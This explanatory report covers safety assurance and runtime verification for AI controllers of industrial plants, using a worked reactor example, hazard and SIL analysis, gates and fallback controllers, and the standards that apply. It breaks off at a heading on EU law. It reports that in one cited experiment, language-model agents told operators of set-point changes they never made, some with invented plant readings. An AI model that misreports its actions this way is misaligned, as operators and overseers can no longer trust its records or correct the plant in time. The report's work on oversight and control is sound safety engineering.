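# Safety assurance and runtime verification for AI controllers of industrial processes

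## How an AI controller fits into an industrial plant

An AI controller of an industrial process is a learned policy or a language-model agent whose outputs change physical equipment. It can move a valve directly, or it can change a set-point, the target value that a simpler controller then holds. Safety assurance means showing with evidence that the AI controller should be allowed to take a given action in a given plant. Runtime verification is the part of safety assurance done while the plant runs, when software checks each command before the equipment moves.

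AI controllers already run parts of working plants. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that its reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward) directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. A project at the chemical company ENEOS Materials aimed to have a learned policy set valves that operators had been moving by hand, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

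A safety-relevant action is a command that could cause or worsen a hazard if it were wrong, late or missing. Many of an AI controller's actions don't meet this definition. A slightly wasteful steam setting, for example, only costs money. Koelemij (2026), who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the risk depends on a model's authority rather than its capability. A very capable model that only gives advice can mislead an operator, but with permission to write set-points it can heat the reactor directly. So it matters a great deal where the model's commands enter the plant and what lies between that point and the valve.

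### From sensor to valve

The smallest unit of plant automation is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how it works. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with the set-point and computes an output, and an actuator (a valve, motor or breaker) changes the process in response. Then the sensor measures again. Sensors and actuators are called field devices. The controller usually runs a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) algorithm, whose output depends on how far the measurement is from the set-point, how much that error has built up, and how fast it is changing.

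Many loops run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a fixed program and write their outputs. In larger plants, a distributed control system connects local controllers to a supervisory computer, which sends them set-points and collects measurements. Loops can also be nested. For example, a temperature loop can set the target for a flow loop, which moves the valve. According to NIST, loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. All this ordinary automation, which is meant to keep the plant at its set-points, is called the basic process control system.

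Site-wide systems that schedule production and store data sit above the systems that supervise individual processes, and the business network sits above both. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, numbers the layers from 0 to 5. Field devices are level 0, local controllers are level 1, supervision of a single process is level 2, site-wide supervision is level 3, and the business network is level 5. According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

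The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then it brings the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot develop. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Engineers use four safety integrity levels to specify how reliable each safety function must be. NIST notes that plants historically kept the safety system physically separate from the rest of the control system. Some newer products combine the two, though the safety part must still meet the same standard. Separation is meant to keep the trip working despite faults in the basic process control system, including an AI controller's mistakes. Koelemij's practical rule is that an AI system should have no way to change trip settings or to suppress or bypass safety functions.

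A plant's safe state may require some equipment to keep running, such as the cooling pump on a hot reactor. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes passive protective actions, such as closing a valve or removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. An AI controller that does nothing, or refuses to act, is therefore safe in some conditions and dangerous in others.

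HSE also distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip responds to the state of the plant, for example by stopping the feed when the temperature is too high. An interlock responds to a command from an operator or the control system, and blocks the command if it might start a hazard. The condition it tests is called a permissive, for example "the agitator is running" before the feed valve may open. Interlocks reset themselves once the condition is true again, but trips should not unless someone has justified the automatic reset.

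### Three kinds of AI controller

A learned policy that moves valves maps current measurements to a valve position, either replacing a PID loop or working inside one. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) finds that many researchers augment the PID controller instead of replacing it, either by letting the learned part tune it or by building its structure into the neural network. The policy has to produce each output within the loop's cycle time, which can range from fractions of a second to minutes.

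Much of the checking for this kind of controller happens before the policy takes control. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa's team tests the policy against historical and live plant data, and the plant's engineers then confirm that it connects correctly to the safety and alarm systems. Once the policy is running, the protections against a bad valve position are those the plant already had: limits in the control system, alarms and finally the trip. HSE's guidance, whose references date mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, treats a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. That still seems right. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, similarly finds that models that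 output actions directly have the tightest coupling to the plant and the weakest guarantees.

An optimiser that sends set-points leaves control of the valves to the loops below it. Bloor and colleagues place it above the regulatory layer, where it adjusts targets to meet economic goals as demand or electricity prices change. It usually has minutes or hours to make a decision. The loops below give some protection against bad set-points. In one design that Bloor and colleagues describe, the lower layer is a model predictive controller, which simulates the plant a short time ahead and picks moves that respect the plant's limits. A plain PID loop offers much less protection because it drives the process towards whatever set-point it receives.

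A language-model agent is slow and issues discrete commands, such as changing a set-point, switching on a loop or restarting a conveyor. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) put inference alone at about a second, not counting any wait for an operator to confirm. They place such commands in a separate time band, between interlocks that act in under 50 milliseconds and planning that takes minutes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud-hosted models as comfortably fast enough for supervisory tasks that allow tens of seconds per decision, and leaves fast regulation to conventional control.

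In published work, a fixed program usually checks the agent's commands. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set-points on a real air-drying plant at a Korean research institute, prompting them every ten minutes. Ordinary code checked whether each command's set-point was on the permitted list, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one. It blocked 25 of 61 commands. That share overstates how badly the agents behaved, because 15 of those commands were for set-points they were not allowed to change, and Joo and Kim had deliberately not told them which one was allowed. The controlled variable reached its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

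In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported set-point changes that they had never made. During one stretch of 3 hours and 10 minutes, an agent issued no commands but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Any record of what an AI controller did therefore has to come from the control system, not from the AI.

These experiments use language models well below the business network, where CISA usually finds them. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Setting the feed to a reactor is a safety decision, though setting the humidity in a test chamber is not obviously one.

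### Gates and fallback controllers

Joo and Kim's layer is an example of a gate, a deterministic component outside the AI that allows or refuses each proposed command. A safety filter instead alters the command just enough to keep the process within limits. The idea of a gate predates AI controllers. HSE asks that a control system prevent or verify operator commands that might force the protective system to act, and the standard should be at least as strict for commands from a model.

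A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the AI is not allowed to act. D'Agati and colleagues point to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a sophisticated controller with a verified one and switches to the verified one when the first starts to behave incorrectly. Unlike a gate, which allows or blocks a single command, a Simplex switch determines which controller runs the process.

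The safeguards a plant needs depend on the kind of AI. If a gate blocks an agent's request to restart a conveyor, the conveyor stays stopped, usually without harm. If it blocks an optimiser's new set-point, the control loops keep holding the old one. But if it blocks the output of a policy that moves valves, the valve stays where it was while the process keeps changing, and after a few cycles nothing is controlling the plant. Such a policy needs a fallback controller ready to take over the valve. CISA more generally calls for a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. *From Detection to Action* (2026) includes one in a language-model system for fault recovery, for use when no proposed plan passes its checks.

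### The example reactor

One small cooled reactor serves for the worked calculations throughout. Its temperature T, in °C, changes each minute by

dT/dt = 0.2F − 0.04(T − 20)

where F is the feed in kg/min. The reaction gives off heat, so each kg/min of feed warms the reactor by 0.2 °C a minute. Cooling takes away 0.04 °C a minute for every degree above 20 °C. The two balance at T = 20 + 5F, which puts the reactor at a steady 90 °C when F = 14. The operating limit is 95 °C. At 110 °C an independent trip, with its own thermometer and its own valve, shuts off the feed. The AI controller chooses F, and a flow loop in the basic process control system moves the feed valve, fast enough that the delay does not matter here.

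The AI controller now proposes raising F to 20. The new balance point is 120 °C, above both the operating limit and the trip. Starting from 90 °C, the temperature after t minutes is

T(t) = 120 − 30e^(−0.04t)

The temperature climbs at 1.2 °C a minute at first, passes 95 °C after about 4.6 minutes and reaches the 110 °C trip point after about 27.5 minutes.

This linear model holds only near the operating point. It makes heat release depend on the feed alone, whereas real exothermic (heat-releasing) reactions speed up as they get hotter. Heat release can then exceed cooling, and the temperature runs away instead of levelling off. HSE warns that such reactions tend to be unstable and that losing a single utility can be enough to cause a runaway. Its example is an agitator that loses its blades, so that heat no longer reaches the cooling surface. Because the model holds near the operating point,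 4.6 minutes to the operating limit is a fair estimate. The 27.5 minutes to the trip is probably too long, and the prediction that the temperature will settle at 120 °C is not credible.

### Wrong reading, wrong decision, late command

Three different failures can push this reactor past 95 °C, and a check that catches one of them may miss the others.

Suppose the thermometer reads 6 °C low. The AI controller raises the feed to 15.2 kg/min, which brings the display to 90 °C and the reactor to 96 °C. The decision was correct for the data, so a more capable model or a PID loop would have done the same, and a gate that only compared that thermometer with the limit would have passed every step. Plants do operate with inaccurate instruments. In Joo and Kim's plant, one dew-point transmitter reads high, and the operators leave it out of their judgments. An accurate sensor can also mislead. HSE recommends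 measuring agitator torque instead of shaft speed because a shaft without blades still turns.

In the proposal to raise F to 20, the thermometer is right and the command arrives at once, but the decision is wrong. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this kind of failure. In its experiments, language models chose the set-points of a simulated chemical plant. The plant's PI loops (PID without the derivative part) acted every 36 seconds, while the models' decisions were at least 15 minutes apart. The models could also query a forward simulation that started from the exact state of the plant and included the disturbance under way, so poor state estimates cannot explain their mistakes.

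Three of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one, the model misdiagnosed a problem with the feed composition as a sticking valve, and a downstream vessel overfilled. In another, the plant would have recovered without help, but the model made five changes that together drained the same vessel. Every change that reached the plant had passed the checks, which for most kinds of change included a six-hour simulation of that change on its own. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right response was to leave the plant alone. They did far better than a stripped-down set of control loops, under which the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs, but it tripped in no runs under its full conventional control.

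A command can arrive too late to be safe even when the reading and decision behind it were correct. Suppose the reactor has cooled to 80 °C, and the AI controller proposes a feed of 20 kg/min for five minutes to warm it up. Starting from 80 °C, this would bring the reactor to 87.3 °C, which is within the limit. But while the proposal waits for confirmation, an operator brings the reactor back to 90 °C by hand. The same feed would now bring it to 95.4 °C, over the limit. D'Agati and colleagues describe a similar case in a factory, in which an agent decides to restart a conveyor, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam, and the restart command still arrives, well formed. *Approved Too Late* (2026) makes the point that approvals can also expire as the plant's state changes.

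Delay is also harmful when the command is still correct. If F has gone to 20 by mistake, a command to return it to 14 stops the temperature at 93.4 °C if given after three minutes, but at 99.9 °C if given after ten.

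## Deciding which equipment the AI may command

Before an AI controller gets access to a valve, the plant's engineers must work out what harm a bad command to that valve could do and how reliably another safeguard would prevent it. Some commands are harmless, and the controller can give them freely. Others depend so heavily on an automatic shutdown (a trip) to prevent harm that the engineers must either build a better trip or withhold the command.

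### Finding the hazards

The usual way to look for hazards in a process plant is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant one pipe or vessel at a time and pairs guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each pair that makes sense, the team lists causes, consequences and safeguards. The example reactor also has a relief valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. The "more flow" row for the reactor's feed line is shown below.

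| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | AI controller sets the feed too high; flow loop fails with the valve open | At 20 kg/min, over 95 °C in about 4.6 minutes; possible runaway and burst vessel | Trip at 110 °C; relief valve | Cap the feed that the AI controller can set |

The cap follows from the reactor's balance, T = 20 + 5F. At 15 kg/min the temperature settles at the operating limit of 95 °C, so any higher feed eventually pushes the temperature above it.

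In this row the AI controller is just one more cause of high flow, and the row leaves out the times when a perfectly ordinary flow is dangerous. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding those because it starts from the commands. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A controller can fail to give a command that the plant needs, give one that it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. Applied to the reactor's feed, the method gives:

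| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | AI controller does not stop the feed when cooling fails | Stop the feed within 1.8 minutes of losing cooling |
| Given wrongly | AI controller keeps feeding while the agitator is stopped | No feed unless the agitator is turning and mixing |
| Wrong timing | AI controller starts the feed before cooling water is flowing | Cooling first, then feed |
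| Wrong duration | AI controller holds a warm-up feed of 20 kg/min, begun at 80 °C, for more than 11.7 minutes | End the warm-up feed before then |

Each constraint is an unsafe action restated as a prohibition. Thomas does the same in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* for a reactor with a toxic catalyst, where the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open.

The 1.8 minutes is short because a feed of 14 kg/min with no cooling heats the reactor by 2.8 °C a minute, and the reactor would reach the trip in 7.1 minutes. Joo and Kim prompted their language-model agents every ten minutes, so an agent on that schedule could not be relied on to stop the feed in time.

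The agitator row describes a hazard at normal flow. *What If Your Agitator Fails?*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that if the agitator stops, the reaction slows or stops and unreacted material builds up. On restart, the material may react faster than the cooling can cope with. Suppose the feed continues at 14 kg/min through a 30-minute stoppage. If the reaction stops completely and the cooling keeps working, the reactor cools to about 41 °C and collects 420 kg of unreacted feed. Each kilogram can warm the reactor by 0.2 °C, or 84 °C in all, so a sudden restart could take it to about 125 °C. The trip would shut the feed valve at 110 °C, but that would not prevent the rise because the feed is already inside. An AI controller that used only the temperature would make things worse by adding feed as the reactor cooled.

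A HAZOP team would probably find this hazard under a separate row for agitation. STPA attaches it to the feed command, where a gate can check for it. The context in each row must be the true condition of the plant ("the agitator is stopped"), not the controller's model of it. An action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists because, as the *STPA Handbook* explains, the safeguard also fails in the worst case.

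The next step is to ask why the controller would give each unsafe command. Its hardware might fail, its algorithm might be wrong or become wrong as the plant changes, or its model of the process might be inaccurate. A learned controller can give an unsafe command without any component failing. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) lists such scenarios for warehouse robots at Amazon, as part of a framework still in development. In one, a change in lighting lowers the accuracy of the robot's perception from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. In another, 50 robots share a system meant for 20, and delays rise from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

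In the reactor, drift can take the form of fouling. If deposits on the cooling surface cut the cooling by 10%, the reactor settles at 97.8 °C instead of 90 °C at the usual feed of 14 kg/min. A policy trained on the clean reactor might not correct for that, and a feed cap of 15 kg/min wouldn't block the 14 kg/min command.

There is some evidence that STPA finds more than older methods. Thomas cites a blind study at EPRI, an American electricity research institute, in which only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and the comparisons are mostly with fault trees and failure-mode analyses, not with HAZOP. A plant that already has a HAZOP should keep it and run STPA on the commands the AI controller will give.

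### How often the trip may fail

How much authority the AI controller can have over the feed depends on how often its mistakes would reach the trip, and how often the trip would then fail. In IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, IEC (2003) sets these bands for the safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
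|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability column suits a trip, which acts only on demand. HSE uses it for functions that face no more than one demand a year, and uses failures per hour for functions that face more frequent demands.

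A layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) finds the level that a trip needs. In its simplest form, which Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, sets out, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the trouble by the probability that each layer fails:

accidents per year = demands per year × P(trip fails) × P(relief valve fails)

The target for the example reactor is at most 2×10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in 50,000 years. The relief valve fails once in 100 demands. If the AI controller causes 0.1 demands a year and P is the probability that the trip fails on demand, then 0.1 × P × 0.01 must be no more than 2×10⁻⁵. The trip may therefore fail at most 2 times in 100, which is in the SIL 1 band. At one demand a year, it may fail at most 2 times in 1,000, which is SIL 2.

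The specification has to state the maximum probability of failure on demand, 0.02, as well as SIL 1. A trip can qualify as SIL 1 and still fail almost once in ten demands, which would give about 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, five times the target.

The requirement moves from SIL 1 to SIL 2 once demands exceed 0.2 a year. This calculation also allocates the whole target to accidents that the AI controller starts. If the target must also cover cooling failures and flow-loop failures, which each add 0.1 demands a year, the total is 0.3 and the trip may fail at most 6.7 times in 1,000 demands. So the reactor needs a SIL 2 trip even if the AI controller causes few demands.

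Analysts sometimes reduce the result further with conditional modifiers. AIChE's *overview of conditional modifiers* describes these as probabilities that mostly apply after a release, such as the chance that someone is nearby. The example uses no conditional modifiers and counts every release as an accident.

Without protection layers, nothing reduces the probability that a control error will lead to an accident. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, describes a reactor that ran at 150 °C, only 45 °C below the temperature at which its contents underwent runaway decomposition. Operators set the steam and cooling water by hand, from experience. The reactor had no temperature or pressure alarms, no automatic shutdown and no system for dumping or quenching the contents.

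### The limit on what an ordinary control system can claim

The figure of 0.1 demands a year comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which covers control systems that don't conform to the standard. The clause forbids analysts to assume that dangerous failures of such a system cause demands at a rate lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is 0.088 a year, or about one failure in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1. The 2016 edition keeps the limit, and HSE uses the same number.

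Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994 and runs the consultancy Kenexis, concedes that the figure is pessimistic about hardware. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have ten loop failures a year. He defends the figure for two reasons. People can alter an ordinary loop, or leave it in manual, with little oversight. Also, 10⁻⁵ an hour is where SIL 1 begins for functions in continuous use, so anyone who claims a better rate must design, test and maintain the controller as a SIL 1 system.

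A safety assessment should not credit a learned controller with a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a design change can remove, and that machine learning has the same problem and more. Hardware failure rates describe parts that fail at random, so they can't tell an engineer how often a policy will meet a situation that it handles badly. Operating experience can't easily supply that rate either, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

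*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, similarly finds a gap between how developers build AI and the methods that safety standards recommend. It advises precaution where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains.

The limit is also only the best rate that anyone may claim, and a particular AI controller could do much worse. In Alhazmi's simulations, the plant tripped in three of 156 runs under language models, or one in 52. At that rate, a plant that gave such a model one abnormal situation a week would trip about once a year, which is the case that needs a SIL 2 trip. Three trips are too few for a firm estimate, and the disturbances were deliberate, but the result does not support assuming 0.1.

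A gate could reduce the number of demands, though the standard limits the credit for that too. A protection layer inside the basic process control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Kenexis explains in a later discussion of the standard that if the control system also started the event, the analyst may count only one such layer. If the AI controller's commands, the gate and the operators' high-temperature alarm all run through the control system, the engineers may take credit for the gate or the alarm, but not both.

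The full tenfold credit would reduce demands from one a year to 0.1 a year and bring the trip back to SIL 1. The gate qualifies for that credit only if it is documented, regularly tested, protected against tampering, and separate from whatever equipment failed. Teaching slides from Purdue University give the last requirement as a rule against taking credit for equipment in the failed loop. A gate that reads the same thermometer as the AI controller therefore gets no credit for protecting against an error in that thermometer.

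### Whether AI belongs in the safety system

Koelemij argues that a controller should never be its own last protection, so an AI system should not be both optimiser and protector. The protection layers should be deterministic and validated separately. If one model both set the feed and decided when to trip, the misjudgement that caused the demand could also prevent the trip. If it did so every time, the reactor would have 10⁻³ accidents a year, fifty times the target. If it did so in only one demand out of ten, the rate would still be about six times the target.

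This argument is much weaker against a separate model with its own sensors, used only for protection. A SIL 1 trip for the reactor is allowed to fail 2 times in 100, which is not an extreme demand on a good detector. Catching 149 out of 149 test emergencies would support that figure with 95% confidence. But the tests would have to resemble the emergencies the plant will actually have, including ones nobody has thought of. Meeting the standard also takes much more than a test score. The IET warns that adding AI makes the whole system more complex, which can reduce its integrity when someone later modifies it.

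The best argument for learned detectors is that a fixed trip acts only on the variables its designers chose. During the agitator stoppage, the reactor's temperature falls, so a trip set at 110 °C does nothing while the danger builds. A detector that combined motor torque, feed and cooling-water temperature could flag that the reactor was releasing too little heat for the feed going in. IET notes that AI already detects wear in mechanical devices. But an engineer could catch this fault with a simple heat balance. Learned detectors would be most useful for patterns that nobody has written down, which are also the hardest to test for.

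A plant can get much of the benefit by keeping the detector outside the safety instrumented system and letting it stop the feed, with no means of blocking or delaying the trip. The trip is then still available if the detector misses a hazard. Marszal describes a similar conventional arrangement for furnaces that heat liquid in tubes. When the liquid flow drops, the control system turns the burner down to a minimum flame, which avoids a slow purge and relight. If the flow doesn't recover in time, the safety system puts the flame out.

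The detector's drawback is false alarms. Every unnecessary stop loses production and leads to a restart, which has its own hazards, and operators may start to ignore or disable a detector that is often wrong. Analysts should give it no credit in the LOPA until it has passed the same tests as any other layer. On those terms it seems worth having, but it does not weaken the case for a deterministic trip.

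### What independence requires

Multiplying probabilities in a LOPA is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of whatever started the event. Where they aren't, Jahanian recommends a fault tree, which can represent the shared parts.

If the AI controller and the trip share a sensor, a single fault can create a demand on the trip and prevent the trip from detecting it. Suppose they shared a thermometer that stuck at 85 °C. The controller would keep adding feed to reach 90 °C, and the trip would never act. IEC therefore bars this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Using two instruments doesn't fully solve the problem. Kenexis gives the example of two flow transmitters connected separately to the same pipe, where the same material can plug both connections.

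The argument for separate valves is similar. If the feed valve jams open, a trip that relies on it can't stop the feed, so the example reactor's trip has its own valve. The relief valve needs attention too, because material that plugs a sensor might also plug the valve.

Shared electronics are easier to overlook. Kenexis's list includes processors, input and output cards, networks, engineering tools and bypass switches. A standby controller doesn't count as independent, because it shares firmware and other parts with the main one and takes over only if something detects the fault. Two copies of one policy likewise count as a single layer, because they will make the same mistake on the same input. IEC allows the control and safety systems to exchange operating information if this can't compromise safety, so the AI controller can read the trip's thermometer over a one-way link.

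People can also cause two systems to fail together. HSE lists maintenance procedures and personnel among the things two systems may share. A technician who calibrates both thermometers against the same faulty reference makes both wrong. IEC requires the team that assesses a safety system to include at least one senior person from outside the design project.

AI development adds another shared source of error. If one group of engineers uses the same simulation to train the policy, set the gate's limits and choose the trip point, a mistake in the simulation affects all three. Someone who did not build the AI controller should derive the trip point from separate data.

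### A table of authority for the example reactor

These results are enough to divide commands into those the AI controller may give alone, those that need a person's approval, and those it may never give. The division holds only within stated operating conditions, which Khlaaf calls an operational design domain. For this reactor, the agitator must be mixing, cooling water flowing, and the temperature between 80 and 95 °C. Outside those conditions, the AI controller may only read measurements, stop the feed, or hand over to the fallback controller, unless a person approves a restart.

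The AI controller may set the feed without approval up to 14.5 kg/min, at which the reactor settles at 92.5 °C. This limit would have blocked the feed of 15.2 kg/min that the controller chose when its thermometer read 6 °C low. But losing little more than 3% of the cooling would use up the margin, so the limit can't replace a check on how well the cooling is working. The controller may always stop the feed because doing so brings this reactor to a safe state. The gate blocks any command that isn't in the table.

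| Command | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read any measurement, including the trip's | Alone | Moves no equipment |
| Set the feed between 12 and 14.5 kg/min | Alone | Settles between 80 and 92.5 °C |
| Stop the feed, or hand over to the fallback controller | Alone, at any time | Leads to a safe state or to trusted control |
| Hold the feed below 12, or between 14.5 and 15 kg/min | With approval | Unreacted feed may build up in a cool reactor; little margin at the top |
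| Raise the feed to at most 20 kg/min for at most five minutes | With approval | Stays under 95 °C only if the reactor starts at 89 °C or below |
| Restart the feed after a stop | With approval | Unreacted feed may already be in the reactor |
| Set any other feed above 15 kg/min | Never | Can take the reactor over 95 °C |
| Reduce the cooling water or stop the agitator | Never | Either can start a runaway at normal feed |
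| Change, bypass or reset the trip | Never | The trip must work when the AI controller is wrong |
| Change alarm settings, the gate's limits or this table | Never | The AI controller could extend its own authority |

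## Finding out which standards and laws apply

Which standards and laws apply to an AI controller depends mainly on what it is used for. The same model is subject to much stricter rules if it decides when to trip a reactor than if it only adjusts the feed. The plant's engineers therefore have to settle the AI's role before they can tell which standards and laws apply. Several of these are unfinished or don't take effect until 2027 or 2028.

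### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI

The best starting point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It offers advice, not requirements, so nobody can certify a controller against it. It sorts AI by usage level, meaning the AI's relation to a safety function, and by class, meaning how far existing methods can assure it. The usage levels look like this for the example reactor:

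| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inside a safety function | A model that decides when to trip the feed |
| B | In the development of a safety function | A language model that drafts the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to influence it | The AI controller that sets the feed |
| D | Outside, with no way to influence it | A model that reads plant data over a one-way link to forecast sales |

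A controller that moves valves directly is at level C because its mistakes place demands on the trip. The same applies to an optimiser or a language-model agent that changes set-points. If engineers also use the agent to write trip logic, that work is at level B and needs its own review.

Level D is hard for any controller to reach. For instance, capping the feed doesn't separate the AI controller from the hazard, because even a normal feed is dangerous while the agitator is stopped.

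The classes depend on which methods are available. Engineers can develop and review class I AI with existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the required properties. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would be enough.

A small learned policy with fixed weights could be class II, or even class I. If it set a feed from the reactor's temperature alone, an engineer could check its output at every tenth of a degree from 80 to 95 °C in 151 runs. Ten inputs with 151 values each would give about 6×10²¹ combinations, too many to run, so the engineer would need mathematical bounds or statistical tests instead. Even with one input, the engineer would need a specification of what the policy should do to judge whether its outputs were right. ISO/IEC lists the lack of such a specification among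 the problems of verifying AI.

An optimiser's class depends on the kind of model it uses. ISO/IEC considers assurance feasible where the model rests on a known scientific relationship, as in a heat-balance optimiser. Assurance is much harder where the model learned its behaviour from data and no scientific model exists. Such an optimiser is class II at best.

A language-model agent is probably class III today. Its inputs include open-ended text, the same input can produce different outputs, and nobody can list the situations it might misread. That doesn't rule it out at level C, but the safety argument has to rest on the gate and the trip rather than on the agent. The ISO/IEC document's scope explicitly includes this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.

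### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard behind IEC 61511, the process-industry standard. It covers systems that carry out safety functions, so it applies to the reactor's trip and to any AI inside the trip. It doesn't apply to an AI controller that isn't credited with reducing risk in the safety analysis. But if a company claims that its controller's dangerous failure rate is below the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the standard applies to that controller too.

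The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the document as in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

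BSI, the British standards body, opened a draft of Part 1 for comment. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III software only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs the software. Under that wording, a company could claim SIL 2 for a computer but not for the language model running on it.

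Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. BSI's draft applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without stating whether they are included. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI but doesn't resolve this. Until IEC publishes the final text, engineers should assume that the standard offers no way to certify class III software.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. Part 1 is a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, class II software will have no complete route to compliance until TS 22440 is published.

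The third edition also affects plants that keep AI out of their safety functions. It has more detailed requirements for staff competence and assessor independence, and its hazard analysis covers human factors and security. An AI controller that an attacker could reach over the network would therefore belong in the trip's hazard analysis.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies is more specific about operation than either standard. The agencies are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not law, and its disclaimer describes all actions taken under it as voluntary.

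CISA's most restrictive advice is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI controller mistakenly sets the example reactor's feed to 20 kg/min, an operator who has to approve the command can stop it, but one who only watches the screen has less than five minutes to notice and correct the error. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which they will need when the AI hands over control.

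CISA asks operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. The thresholds have to be numbers that ordinary software can test. The reactor's operating conditions already include one, since the AI controller can no longer set the feed when the temperature is outside 80 to 95 °C. A performance threshold could be a temperature more than 2 °C from target for ten minutes. CISA gives no figures, so each plant would have to justify its own.

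The failsafe then needs a fallback that can take control. CISA wants plants to update their existing safety and incident-response procedures to include the AI's failure states and the steps for bypassing or replacing it. For the reactor, the procedures would name the fallback controller, state who can switch to it, and cover the case where the AI stops responding while the feed valve is open.

CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any human user or ordinary machine. Without a separate identity, investigators could not tell whether the AI or an operator had changed a set point.

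CISA says that AI standards written for industrial control are lacking, since existing ones mostly suit office computing. Its guidance covers some of what is missing, but an operator could follow all of it and still lack evidence that a particular command is safe.

### Duties under EU law

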